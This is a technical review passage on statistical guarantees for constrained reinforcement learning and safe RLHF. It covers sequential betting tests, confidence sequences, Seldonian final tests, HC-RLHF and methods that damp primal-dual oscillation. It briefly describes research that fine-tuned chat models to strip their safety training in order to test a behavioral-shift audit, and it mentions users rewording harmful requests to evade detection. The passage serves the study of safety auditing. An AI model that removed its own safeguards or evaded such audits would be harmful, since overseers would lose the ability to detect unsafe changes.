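which is at most 1 if the model fails the requirement. The bets then have no tendency to make money. Ville's inequality turns this into a guarantee: a non-negative stake that starts at 1 and never grows on average has at most a probability of $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. Russo and colleagues certify checkpoint $k$ if the stake reaches $1/\alpha_k$ at any point in the batch.

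With a 1% limit on violations, $q = 0.99$. If $r = 0.995$, a clean response multiplies the stake by about 1.005 and a violation halves it. If this is the only check, the stake must reach 20, which takes 595 clean responses when there are no violations. Each violation adds about 138 to the number of clean responses needed. Setting $r = 1$ lowers the 595 to 299, the same as the clean-batch rule, but then a single violation reduces the stake to zero. To avoid depending on one guess, Russo and colleagues divide the starting stake among several values of $r$ and add up the results.

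With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every certified checkpoint meets the requirement, so after training the developer can release whichever certified checkpoint has the highest reward. An earlier version of the method pooled the evidence from all the checkpoints. It could show that at least one was good enough, but identifying which one required assuming that the model doesn't get worse with training. That assumption is doubtful in constrained training, because a falling multiplier can let a compliant policy drift back over its limit. Even with the newer method, a certificate that one checkpoint meets the requirement gives no information about whether the next one does.

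The test also requires the developer to draw a new batch of prompts for each checkpoint and keep it out of training until the decision on that checkpoint. If the developer adjusts the training after seeing a failure and then reuses the same prompts, the new policy depends on those prompts, and no split of the error rate can correct for this.

### Confidence sequences

Repeated checking can also mean checking a fixed policy's results as they accumulate and stopping when they look good, so that the sample size depends on the results. According to *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), ordinary large-sample intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. A normal 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value in a single check. The chance that it misses at least once is about 14% with five equally spaced checks and 19% with ten, and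 it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

A confidence sequence fixes this. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a sequence of confidence intervals that is uniformly valid over an unbounded time. For a true expected score $\mu$ and an interval $C_n$ after $n$ responses, the difference from ordinary intervals is in the position of "for all $n$":

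$$\text{ordinary: } \Pr(\mu \in C_n) \ge 1-\alpha \text{ for all } n; \qquad \text{sequence: } \Pr(\mu \in C_n \text{ for all } n) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The developer can look after every response and stop for any reason. One way to build such a sequence is to run the bets described above against every possible value of $\mu$ and keep the values that no bet has yet ruled out. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard construction gives the interval

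$$\bar s_n \pm \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{n\rho^2}\right)\ln\frac{1 + n\rho^2}{\alpha^2}},$$

where $\bar s_n$ is the average score so far and the developer chooses $\rho$ in advance to make the interval narrowest near a particular sample size. The next table uses $\rho^2 = 0.0083$, which suits about 1,000 responses, and compares the result with an ordinary interval for a match rate near one half.

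| Responses | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.098 | ±0.191 |
| 1,000 | ±0.031 | ±0.048 |
| 10,000 | ±0.010 | ±0.016 |

At 1,000 responses, the confidence sequence is about 55% wider than the ordinary interval, and matching the ordinary interval's width would take roughly 2.4 times as many responses. If the developer plans only ten checks, splitting the error rate across them gives a narrower interval than the confidence sequence, since it widens the ordinary interval by 43%. With 100 checks, splitting widens it by 78%, so the confidence sequence is the better choice.

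Learned costs are harder to check repeatedly because they usually have no fixed limits. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* gives confidence sequences that use a large-sample approximation instead of such limits. They allow any number of checks, but like the t bound, they can be wrong if the average depends heavily on a few very harmful responses that haven't appeared yet.

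### Confidence sequences for language models

Researchers have started to apply these methods to language models, mostly to reduce evaluation costs. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds a confidence sequence for a model's score on a benchmark. The evaluator uses earlier models' answers to the same questions to predict the new model's answers and choose which questions to ask next, and can stop once the interval is narrow enough. This could suit a training run, where the predictions would be based on earlier checkpoints' answers.

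A benchmark is a finite pool of prompts, but a threshold usually applies to all the prompts users might send. *CELEUS* (2026) divides its error rate into two parts. One covers the estimate of the model's average risk on the pool, and the other covers the difference between the pool and the population it came from. Without the second part, a developer who tested all 3,000 prompts in a validation set might wrongly conclude that no sampling error remained.

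Richter, He and colleagues used bets to detect whether a model's behaviour has changed. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), they send each prompt to a baseline model and to the current one, and score both responses from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network trained on the earlier batches bets on how the two sets of scores differ. For baseline score $b_i$ and current score $b_i'$, the stake grows or shrinks by

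$$\frac{1 + \phi(b_i) - \phi(b_i')}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

where $\phi$ is the network's output and $\epsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor is willing to tolerate. When the stake reaches 20, the auditor concludes, at a 5% error rate, that the change exceeds $\epsilon$.

To test this, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. With $\epsilon = 0$ and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. When they compared the original models with themselves, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

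This audit controls a different error from a compliance check. The auditor assumes that nothing has changed and limits the chance of a false alarm. A developer who wants to show compliance has to assume that the policy violates the constraint and limit the chance of a false pass. If the audit raises no alarm, the policy may comply, or it may violate the constraint by too little to detect with the prompts used so far. The audit is therefore useful for deciding when to stop a run and investigate, but not for approving a release.

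The policy also has to stay the same while the evidence accumulates. A developer who keeps training and pools the responses from every update will get an interval for some average of past policies. Khosravi and Huo consider a specialist model that a hospital or law firm keeps updating on its own data. They argue that a test calibrated before an update is no longer valid afterwards, because the update changes both the model's answers and its confidence scores. Their method places bets as the responses arrive and releases an answer only if its confidence score meets a cut-off that the bets have certified. This limits the error rate among released answers, to 5% in their hospital example, but it does so by withholding doubtful answers, so the underlying policy may still exceed that limit.

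Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends pairing such guarantees with alarms that detect changes. When an alarm goes off, the developer may have to suspend the old guarantee and build a new one. In constrained training, the policy changes at every update by design, so the method of Russo and colleagues restarts from a stake of 1 at each checkpoint.

### One test on held-out prompts

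A developer who needs to approve only one policy can use any number of rough checks to guide training and choose a checkpoint, then freeze that checkpoint and test it once on prompts not used for either purpose. This held-out test needs no correction for the earlier checks. For the 1% limit, it requires 299 clean responses, compared with 75,700 for certifying all 100 checkpoints.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this design for control tasks. It selects one checkpoint per training seed based on ten episodes, then runs that checkpoint for 1,000 episodes. With 95% confidence, ten episodes without a violation show only that the violation rate is below 26%, while 1,000 show that it is below 0.3%. The paper also reports the lowest safety rate of any seed, which an average over seeds would have hidden.

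If a policy fails and the developer trains it further, the test prompts have influenced the new policy and are no longer held out. Each attempt therefore needs new prompts and a share of the total error rate. Five attempts at a 1% error rate each require 459 clean responses per attempt.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, made the final test part of the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. An algorithm $a$ takes data $D$ and returns a policy $a(D)$, and a function $g$ is positive when the policy misbehaves. For one constraint, $g$ is simply the constraint margin with its sign reversed. The algorithm must satisfy

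$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability here covers the random data and so describes the algorithm. A particular policy either meets its constraint or doesn't.

The usual design splits the data into two parts. The algorithm trains a candidate on one part and can reuse that data without limit. It then uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on $g$ that holds with probability $1 - \delta$. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which by convention counts as safe because the developer can keep using an existing policy.

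Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose the dose of insulin before each meal, and the constraint was that a new policy must not cause dangerously low blood sugar more often than the initial policy. A standard algorithm often returned policies that violated this constraint, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm returned no such policy in 200 trials, which would put its failure rate below 1.5% at 95% confidence if the trials were independent.

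An algorithm could achieve the same record by always returning "No Solution Found". Thomas and colleagues therefore also plotted how often their algorithm returned a new policy, and report that it could safely improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data.

The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a violating policy over all runs, including those that return nothing. It doesn't limit the share of returned policies that violate, which a developer who has just received a policy may want to know. Suppose 90% of candidates violate the limit very slightly and pass the test 10% of the time, while the other 10% comply and pass half the time. The algorithm returns a violating policy in 9% of runs, within a permitted 10%. But it returns a compliant one in only 5%, so 64% of the policies it returns violate the limit. Good training before the test is the main protection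 against this.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm also can't regulate an existing policy that someone else trained. A developer could still run the final test on such a policy, but the test would only accept or reject it.

### HC-RLHF step by step

Chittepu and colleagues apply the Seldonian design to Safe RLHF and call the result HC-RLHF, for high-confidence safe RLHF. They first split the prompts into a training set and a safety set, with 72,000 and 4,000 prompts in one experiment. Training then maximises reward, minus a KL penalty, under the inflated constraint $\bar C + K S \le \tau$ on the mean $\bar C$ and standard deviation $S$ of recent costs. Finally, the 90% t bound from the safety set decides whether the algorithm returns the policy. For a batch of $B$ responses and $n_s$ safety prompts, the factor in the constraint is

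$$K = 4\,\frac{t_{0.9,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{0.9,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}},$$

where $t_{0.9,\,m}$ is the 90th percentile of Student's t distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. The multiple-comparisons problem is the reason for the inflation. Training evaluates a long series of policies on the same data, so a policy can come to look safer on that data than it is. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment because they gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness. The factors affect how often a candidate passes, not whether the final test is valid.

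The inflation is large. Four processors with 32 responses each give a batch of 128, for which $K$ is about 0.50. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, the training target is an average cost 2.5 below the limit. The final test uses 4,000 responses and requires an average only 0.10 below the limit. A policy that satisfies the training constraint should therefore pass the final test easily, as long as the safety prompts resemble the training prompts.

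Penalising the standard deviation has a side effect. In the policy update, a response with cost $C$ receives the penalty

$$\lambda\left(C + K\,\frac{C^2 - 2\bar C C}{2S}\right).$$

The penalty rises with $C$ only while $C$ is above $\bar C - S/K$. With $K = 0.5$, once a response is more than two standard deviations safer than average, making it even safer increases its penalty because this widens the spread of costs. Such responses are rare, and the average cost still counts against harmful ones, but the training signal does not always favour lower cost.

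The proof that the final test works is short. Let $\theta$ be the candidate, $g(\theta)$ its true expected cost minus $\tau$, and $U$ the upper bound on $g(\theta)$ from the safety set. The algorithm can fail only if it returns a violating candidate, which requires both $g(\theta) > 0$ and $U \le 0$. In that case the true value lies above its own upper bound, so

$$\Pr\big(g(\theta) > 0 \text{ and } U \le 0\big) \le \Pr\big(g(\theta) > U\big) \le \delta.$$

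The last step holds because training never used the safety set. The candidate therefore doesn't depend on that data and can be treated as a fixed policy that the developer tests once, however many updates came before.

The argument holds only if the safety prompts are independent and the average cost is roughly normally distributed, as the t bound requires. The test must also subtract $\tau$ from each cost, or compare the bound on the cost with $\tau$. The published pseudocode instead compares the cost itself with zero. This makes no difference when $\tau = 0$, but with $\tau = -12$ it would approve a policy whose average cost was −1, which is above the threshold.

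### The evidence for HC-RLHF

The experiments provide stronger evidence for the training constraint than for the final test. The 30 repeated runs described earlier had no failures, but none produced a bad policy for the test to reject, possibly because of the large margin built into training.

Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits on expected cost, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They ran each method once per limit and evaluated the results on a large held-out dataset.

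| Limit $\tau$ | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | met | met |
| −4 | met | met |
| −7 | met | met |
| −9 | violated | met |
| −12 | violated | met |

With one run per limit, this is only suggestive. If the two methods were equally reliable, the two limits where they differ would both favour HC-RLHF a quarter of the time. The paper also gives no margins, so the two violations could be large or small.

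The comparison doesn't show whether HC-RLHF did better because of its stricter training limit or its final test. Safe RLHF trains against $\tau$ itself, so its policy tends to end near $\tau$, where small errors determine whether it complies. Safe RLHF trained with HC-RLHF's stricter limit might have done as well, and Safe RLHF followed by the same final test would probably have returned "No Solution Found" at −9 and −12 if the violations were clear. Either comparison would have separated the two effects.

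The results didn't show that the stricter constraint made the model less helpful. Judging answers to 100 new prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the HC-RLHF model's for helpfulness 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. For harmlessness the split was 46 to 29, with 25 ties, a much less decisive advantage than the cost model suggested at the strictest limits.

A developer who copied the five-limit experiment and then chose among the results would also need to correct for that choice. At $\delta = 0.1$ per run, the chance that at least one of the five runs returns a violating policy could be as high as 50%, or 41% if the runs were independent. To keep that chance to at most 10%, the developer would need to set $\delta = 0.02$ for each run.

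The guarantee covers expected cost as scored by the learned cost model, whose zero point is arbitrary here. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports that cost models built on pairwise comparisons can respond more to superficial keywords than to meaning, and can give positive scores, which are supposed to indicate unsafe responses, to responses that people labelled safe. Testing on more safety prompts would make the estimated cost more precise but would not correct either fault. For a guarantee about harm as people judge it, a developer would have to run the final test on human labels.

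The guarantee also depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as in the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common after release, or that people may reword them to evade detection. Suppose a policy's responses have a cost of −2 on ordinary prompts and +10 on harmful ones. If 5% of prompts are harmful, the average cost is −1.4, which meets a limit of zero. If the share rises to 20%, the average cost becomes +0.4, and the same policy violates the limit.

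## Violations that an average over training hides

A confidence bound on one checkpoint gives no information about the policies from earlier or later in training. In primal-dual training, those policies can differ greatly because the policy's reward tends to oscillate around the threshold. A run can therefore satisfy the constraint on average while many of its iterates violate it.

### Why the policy circles its threshold

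The swings appear even in a model that can give only two answers. As in the earlier example, bold answers score 10 for helpfulness and +2 for cost, cautious answers score 4 and −1, and the limit on expected cost is 0. If the policy answers boldly with probability $p$, the margin is $1 - 3p$ and the Lagrangian is $4 + 6p + \lambda(1 - 3p)$. The best feasible policy has $p = 1/3$ and the correct multiplier is 2. With step sizes $\alpha$ and $\eta$, training repeats

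$$p \leftarrow p + \alpha\,(6 - 3\lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\,(1 - 3p).$$

The change in $p$ depends only on the multiplier, and the change in the multiplier depends only on $p$. So the policy keeps getting bolder while $\lambda$ is below 2, even if it is already over the limit. The multiplier keeps rising while the policy is over the limit, even if it is already high enough to turn the policy round. This produces a cycle:

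| Expected cost | Multiplier | Share of bold answers | Direction of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | Below 2 | Rising | Rising |
| Over the limit | Above 2 | Falling | Rising |
| Under the limit | Above 2 | Falling | Falling |
| Under the limit | Below 2 | Rising | Falling |

The cost peaks as the multiplier passes 2, and the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle later, when the cost has fallen back to the limit. Stooke and colleagues show the same lag in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot.

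With both step sizes at 1/30, a cycle takes about 63 updates, and each cycle is 37% wider than the last until $p$ reaches 0 or 1. Halving the step sizes doubles the cycle length and cuts the growth to 17% per cycle, but the policy still moves away from the solution. Updating the policy and the multiplier alternately instead of simultaneously stops the growth, but the cycles continue.

A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the solution, but sometimes too weakly to make it settle there. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives an example with one prompt and two answers, where the policy may choose the more rewarding answer at most 30% of the time. The starting model already chooses it exactly 30% of the time, so the best policy is the starting model. Yet standard updates with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6 oscillate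 and never settle. This happens because, in a linear approximation near the solution, the KL penalty shrinks the squared size of the swings by about 3% at each simultaneous update, while the circling motion expands it by about 7.6%. With a multiplier step below about 0.24, the shrinkage would exceed the expansion, but the multiplier would respond more slowly to violations.

### What the classical guarantee covers

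*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al.) defines two kinds of convergence. In average-iterate convergence, the average of all the policies and multipliers so far approaches a solution, while in last-iterate convergence, the current policy and multiplier approach one. Standard results from game theory guarantee only average-iterate convergence for the usual updates. The two-answer example shows the difference, since points on a circle average to its centre although none of them is there.

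The average in these results is a mixture of policies. To use it, a developer would have to save every iterate and pick one at random at the start of each episode. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, note that such a mixture is near-optimal only over a large number of episodes and may be far from optimal in each one. With a language model, the developer would have to send each conversation to a random checkpoint. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 iterates would need about 6 terabytes. A user whose conversation went to a violating checkpoint would get no benefit from the compliant ones.

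Averaging the checkpoints' weights would give a single model, but not the one the theory describes. Moskovitz and colleagues tested this on a task with two states, where the agent earns a reward for moving to one of them but may do so at most half the time. Averaging worked when the policy was a table of probabilities but failed when it was a neural network, because a network's outputs are not proportional to its weights. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and answers boldly with probability $\sigma(w)$. Weights of 0.66 and −3.89 give probabilities of 66% and 2%, which average 34%. The average weight is −1.61, which gives 17%. The averaged model is too cautious in this example, but in a large network the error could be in either direction.

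### Two ways of totalling violations

A developer can add up the violations over $K$ updates with or without letting compliant iterates offset the others:

$$V_{\pm} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} -m(\pi_k), \qquad V_{+} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\, -m(\pi_k)\big).$$

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call these the weak and the strong regret in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. If there are several constraints, they use the one with the largest total violation.

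Suppose the margin alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 for 1,000 updates. The total with cancellation is $500 \times 0.1 - 500 \times 0.1 = 0$, so the run complies on average. Without cancellation, the total is 50, because half of the iterates violate the constraint by 0.1 each. The table compares this run with two others.

| Margin during the run | $V_{\pm}$ after 1,000 updates | $V_{+}$ after 1,000 updates | $V_{+}$ after 100,000 updates | Iterates in violation |
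|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 | 50% |
| +0.1 nine times, then −0.9 once | 0 | 90 | 9,000 | 10% |
| $-1/\sqrt{k}$ at update $k$ | 62 | 62 | 631 | 100% |

The last run has the worst total with cancellation and never complies, but it is the only one approaching its threshold. By update 100,000 it violates the constraint by 0.003. It is also the only run whose $V_{+}$ grows more slowly than the number of updates. Growth this slow means that the average violation per update shrinks towards zero. The share of iterates that violate the constraint by $\varepsilon$ or more also shrinks, because there can be at most $V_{+}/\varepsilon$ of them. Slow growth of $V_{\pm}$ does not guarantee either result.

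### Bounds that do not allow cancellation

For years, the known guarantees for Lagrangian methods covered only $V_{\pm}$. In 2020, Efroni and colleagues asked whether any such method could make $V_{+}$ grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Linear programming could already do this, but it requires a lot of computation in large problems.

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave a first positive answer. Its method uses an augmented Lagrangian, which also penalises the square of the violation. Unlike the ordinary update, the resulting policy update depends on how far the policy itself is from the threshold. The paper proves that $V_{+}$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, so 100 times as many episodes produce only about 10 times the total violation. The method needs a policy that meets every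 constraint by a known margin, and runs it for a while before exploring. It must also solve a fairly hard optimization problem in every later episode.

The 2024 method of Müller and colleagues has updates as cheap as those of ordinary primal-dual training. It rewards the policy for staying random and shrinks the multiplier slightly at each step:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\tau)\lambda - \eta\,\hat m\big),$$

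where $\tau$ sets the strength of both changes (the full method also caps the multiplier). Together these changes pull the policy and the multiplier towards a solution instead of letting them circle it. The proven bound on $V_{+}$ grows as $K^{0.93}$, which is only just slower than $K$. Halving the bound on the average violation would take more than 10,000 times as many episodes. In practice the method did better than this, with settings that Müller and colleagues chose by experiment.

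A comparison of the regularised method with the standard algorithm used a small random task with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The constraint was designed to conflict with the reward, because two unrelated random scores would seldom conflict enough to cause oscillations. The standard algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the experiment. A higher learning rate made it oscillate faster, but no learning rate made the oscillations smaller. With the regularised method, the oscillations died down.

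Averaged over five runs, the standard algorithm did better on $V_{\pm}$, the total with cancellation, and the regularised one did better on $V_{+}$. Reporting only $V_{\pm}$ would therefore have made the standard algorithm look better, even though it never stopped violating the constraint.

### Damping the multiplier

The two terms that Stooke and colleagues add to the multiplier damp the oscillations without changing the policy update. With $I_k$ as the running total of past violations, their rule, known as PID control, is

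$$I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} - \hat m_k), \qquad \lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_I I_k - K_P\,\hat m_k + K_D \max(0,\, \hat m_{k-1} - \hat m_k)\big).$$

Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary update. The $K_P$ term lowers the multiplier as soon as the violation starts to shrink, whereas the running total keeps rising until the violation ends.

In robot tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, raising $K_I$ far enough removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the $K_P$ term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings.

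The advantage did not appear in every later comparison. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, both averaged a task score of 2.91. The average safety cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the worst 1% of episodes had safety costs of at least 83 with PID control and 64 without. How much damping helps seems to depend on the task and on how well the developer tuned the ordinary method.

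### Optimistic updates

The methods with the strongest theory for the last iterate change both updates. An optimistic update replaces the current gradient $g_k$ with $2g_k - g_{k-1}$, which assumes that the latest change in the gradient will continue. For the multiplier this gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(2\hat m_k - \hat m_{k-1})\big).$$

If the margin improves from −0.20 to −0.05, the ordinary update still raises the multiplier because the policy still violates the constraint. The optimistic update uses $2(-0.05) - (-0.20) = +0.10$ and lowers the multiplier, which helps prevent an overshoot in the other direction.

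Over a run, the optimistic updates add up to the sum of all violations so far plus the latest violation again. Making only the multiplier update optimistic is therefore PID control with $K_P = K_I$ and $K_D = 0$, apart from the effects of the floor at zero. In the two-answer example with small simultaneous steps, a $K_P$ term of this size just cancels the outward drift, so the policy circles at a constant distance. A larger term pulls it inward. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that for some problems the last iterate fails to converge if only one of the two updates is optimistic, so *ReLOAD* makes both optimistic.

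Moskovitz and colleagues tested *ReLOAD* on five simulated control tasks, chosen because standard agents oscillate on them. *ReLOAD* finished with a higher average score than PID control on all five. The score is the reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. In the walking task with a height limit, the *ReLOAD* agent learned to walk on its knees. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the thresholds in an existing benchmark were so extreme that they prevented oscillations, so good results on that benchmark are weak evidence that a method damps them.

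The convergence proof for *ReLOAD* doesn't cover neural networks. Müller and colleagues add that the proof is for a hypothetical algorithm whose updates nobody can compute efficiently.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, from February 2026, extends last-iterate guarantees to language models. If training could set the probability of every response directly, the last iterate would converge to the solution at a geometric rate. For a real network with noisy gradients, the proof guarantees only that the last iterate ends up within some distance of the solution, which depends on the errors in the policy updates.

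The accompanying experiment trained Alpaca-7B using the reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues. The optimistic run met the safety constraint and finished with higher reward and better safety than the standard run. But the standard run was deliberately unstable. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 in the first round of Safe RLHF, because the experiment used aggressive step sizes to test robustness, according to the paper. The paper reports the results as curves, without a count of the iterates that violated the constraint. The experiment also made only the multiplier's update optimistic and trained the policy with ordinary PPO, so it tested something closer to PID control than to the algorithm in the proof.

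Even if the last iterate converges, it may violate the threshold. The best feasible policy usually meets its threshold exactly, and training can approach that policy from the violating side, as in the last run in the table of totals. Müller and colleagues suggest training against a slightly stricter threshold, so that a policy that narrowly misses it still meets the original.

### Keeping every iterate feasible

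Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) set a harder goal in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They want every policy used during training to be feasible, including the temporary ones tested to choose the next update. Their method is called ZO-LBPG (zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient).

A log barrier replaces the Lagrange multipliers. For constraints with margins $m_i$ and a small constant $\kappa$, the method maximises

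$$J_0(\pi) + \kappa \sum_i \ln m_i(\pi), \qquad \text{whose gradient is} \qquad \nabla J_0 + \sum_i \frac{\kappa}{m_i}\,\nabla m_i.$$

The factor $\kappa/m_i$ acts as a multiplier. With $\kappa = 0.05$, it is 0.06 at a margin of 0.89, 0.29 at a margin of 0.17 and 2 at a margin of 0.025. Because it depends on the current margin rather than past violations, it rises without lag, before the policy reaches the threshold. The method has to start from a feasible policy because the logarithm of a negative margin is undefined.

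A barrier alone doesn't guarantee feasibility, because the developer has only an estimate of the margin and a large update could jump over the threshold. To account for the estimation error, ZO-LBPG subtracts a confidence width $w_i$ from each estimate and uses the lower bound $\underline m_i = \hat m_i - w_i$ in the barrier. If the estimate is 0.25 and the width is 0.10, the factor becomes 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 instead of 0.20, so the barrier pushes harder when the margin is uncertain.

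To prevent jumps, the method limits the distance $s$ that the parameters can move in one update. Let $\bar\beta_i$ be an upper bound on how fast margin $i$ changes in the direction of the update, and $M$ a bound on how sharply that rate can change. Then

$$s \le \frac{\underline m_i}{\sqrt{M \underline m_i} + 2\bar\beta_i} \qquad \text{ensures that} \qquad \bar\beta_i\, s + \tfrac{1}{2} M s^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\underline m_i.$$

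The left side of the second inequality is the most that the margin can fall in one update, so each update removes at most half of the margin. For example, with $\underline m = 0.2$, $\bar\beta = 0.3$ and $M = 1$, the parameters can move by at most 0.19 and the margin can fall by at most 0.076. Many updates in a row could still shrink the margin, but the barrier's opposing effect grows as the margin gets smaller. Under the paper's assumptions, the margin never falls below a fixed positive value.

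"Zeroth-order" means the method estimates gradients from comparisons, without a reward model. It nudges the parameters in a random direction, samples a response from the original policy and one from the nudged policy, and asks judges which response is more helpful and which is more harmless. It repeats this for hundreds of directions and averages the results. The nudges are small enough to keep the nudged policies feasible too. Both policies sample with the same random numbers, so their responses are identical until they pick different tokens. This makes the comparison less noisy. Judges also rate single responses as harmless or not, and the method uses these ratings to estimate the margins.

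At each update, all of the method's estimates fall within their confidence widths with probability at least $1 - \delta$. A union bound over $T$ updates then guarantees that every policy is feasible with probability at least $1 - T\delta$. A 95% guarantee over 300 updates would need $\delta$ to be about 0.00017.

The experiments used much larger values of $\delta$, 0.05 over 2,000 updates in one task and 0.1 over 300 updates in the other. This makes $T\delta$ 100 and 30, so the formula guarantees nothing. Chen and colleagues also estimated the confidence widths from observed standard errors and the bound $M$ from measurements, rather than using known constants. The experiments therefore show how the method behaves with practical settings and don't test the theorem. Using $\delta = 0.1/300$ in the second task would have made the confidence widths about 50% larger, and the policy would probably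 have stayed further from its threshold and been less helpful.

### The ZO-LBPG experiments

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, a primal-dual method that also learns from comparisons and guarantees feasibility only on average. The first task was synthetic, with six states, three actions and three constraints. They ran each method on it with ten seeds at two levels of noise. The second task used three seeds and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters.

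| Task | Method | Infeasible iterates | Worst margin of an iterate | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, low noise | ZPGPD-HF | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0.08 below the best feasible reward |
| Synthetic, low noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.081 | 0.58 below |
| Synthetic, high noise | ZPGPD-HF | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0.18 below |
| Synthetic, high noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.127 | 0.93 below |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.51 | Helpfulness 2.94 |
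| Qwen2.5-3B | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | Helpfulness 2.74 |

In the synthetic task, about two-thirds of ZPGPD-HF's iterates violated at least one constraint. Its average margin over the second half of training was close to zero, so that average would have hidden the violations. This was partly a result of tuning, because Chen and colleagues picked the step sizes that brought the average margin closest to zero. But every setting they tried produced between 33% and 83% infeasible iterates.

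When ZPGPD-HF used the same less noisy comparisons as ZO-LBPG, its share of infeasible iterates fell only from 66.6% to 64.1%, so noise was not the main cause of the violations. This is consistent with the violations coming from the multipliers' oscillations.

Staying feasible meant giving up reward in this task. The starting policy earned a reward of 3.87, and the best feasible policy earned 5.31. ZO-LBPG closed 60% of that gap with low noise and 35% with high noise. ZPGPD-HF closed 94% and 87%, partly by using infeasible policies.

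The language model had to score at least 2.25 on a harmlessness scale from 0 to 5, and it started training with a margin of 0.89. Training for helpfulness alone reduced the margin to about −0.9 within 60 updates. With ZPGPD-HF, the score oscillated around the threshold, while with ZO-LBPG, the margin fell gradually and settled near 0.17.

Each margin is estimated from 1,024 responses, with a standard error of about 0.05. ZPGPD-HF's worst margin is ten standard errors below zero, too far to be due to chance. The estimated margin was more than two standard errors below zero for 31.3% of its iterates. Another 12.2% had negative estimates within two standard errors of zero, so their true margins could have been positive or negative.

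ZO-LBPG's smallest estimated margin, +0.025, is too close to zero to show on its own that the policy complied. But it is the lowest of several hundred estimates, and the lowest of that many is typically about three standard errors below the true margin. If the true margin stayed near 0.17 for most of the run, chance alone would produce a lowest estimate of about 0.02.

From a starting value of 2.39, helpfulness rose by 0.35 with ZO-LBPG and by 0.55 with ZPGPD-HF. Some of this 0.20 difference came from infeasible policies. ZPGPD-HF averaged 2.86 across only the iterates with non-negative estimated margins, which reduces its advantage to 0.12.

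The experiment differs greatly from ordinary fine-tuning. It trained only eight parameters, which controlled how far four weight matrices in two of the model's 36 layers shifted its responses towards being safer or more helpful. The theoretical number of comparisons per update grows with the cube of the number of trained parameters, and a typical fine-tuning run trains millions. The judges were simulated, with random votes based on scores from the Safe RLHF reward and cost models. Each run used about 157 million votes, or 524,000 for each of its 300 updates, far more than human judges could supply. None of the three runs contained an infeasible iterate, but at 95% confidence this shows only that fewer than 63% of future runs would contain one.

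### When violations during training matter

A violation during training does harm if the policy is already acting in the real world. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next, which doesn't undo the crash. The same applies to a model that keeps learning after release, because its iterates answer real users. Chen and colleagues add that people may inspect or deploy policies from the middle of a run, and that human judges have to read what these temporary policies write. In such cases a developer should look at $V_{+}$, the share of violating iterates and the worst margin, and may reasonably accept a less helpful model for fewer violations.

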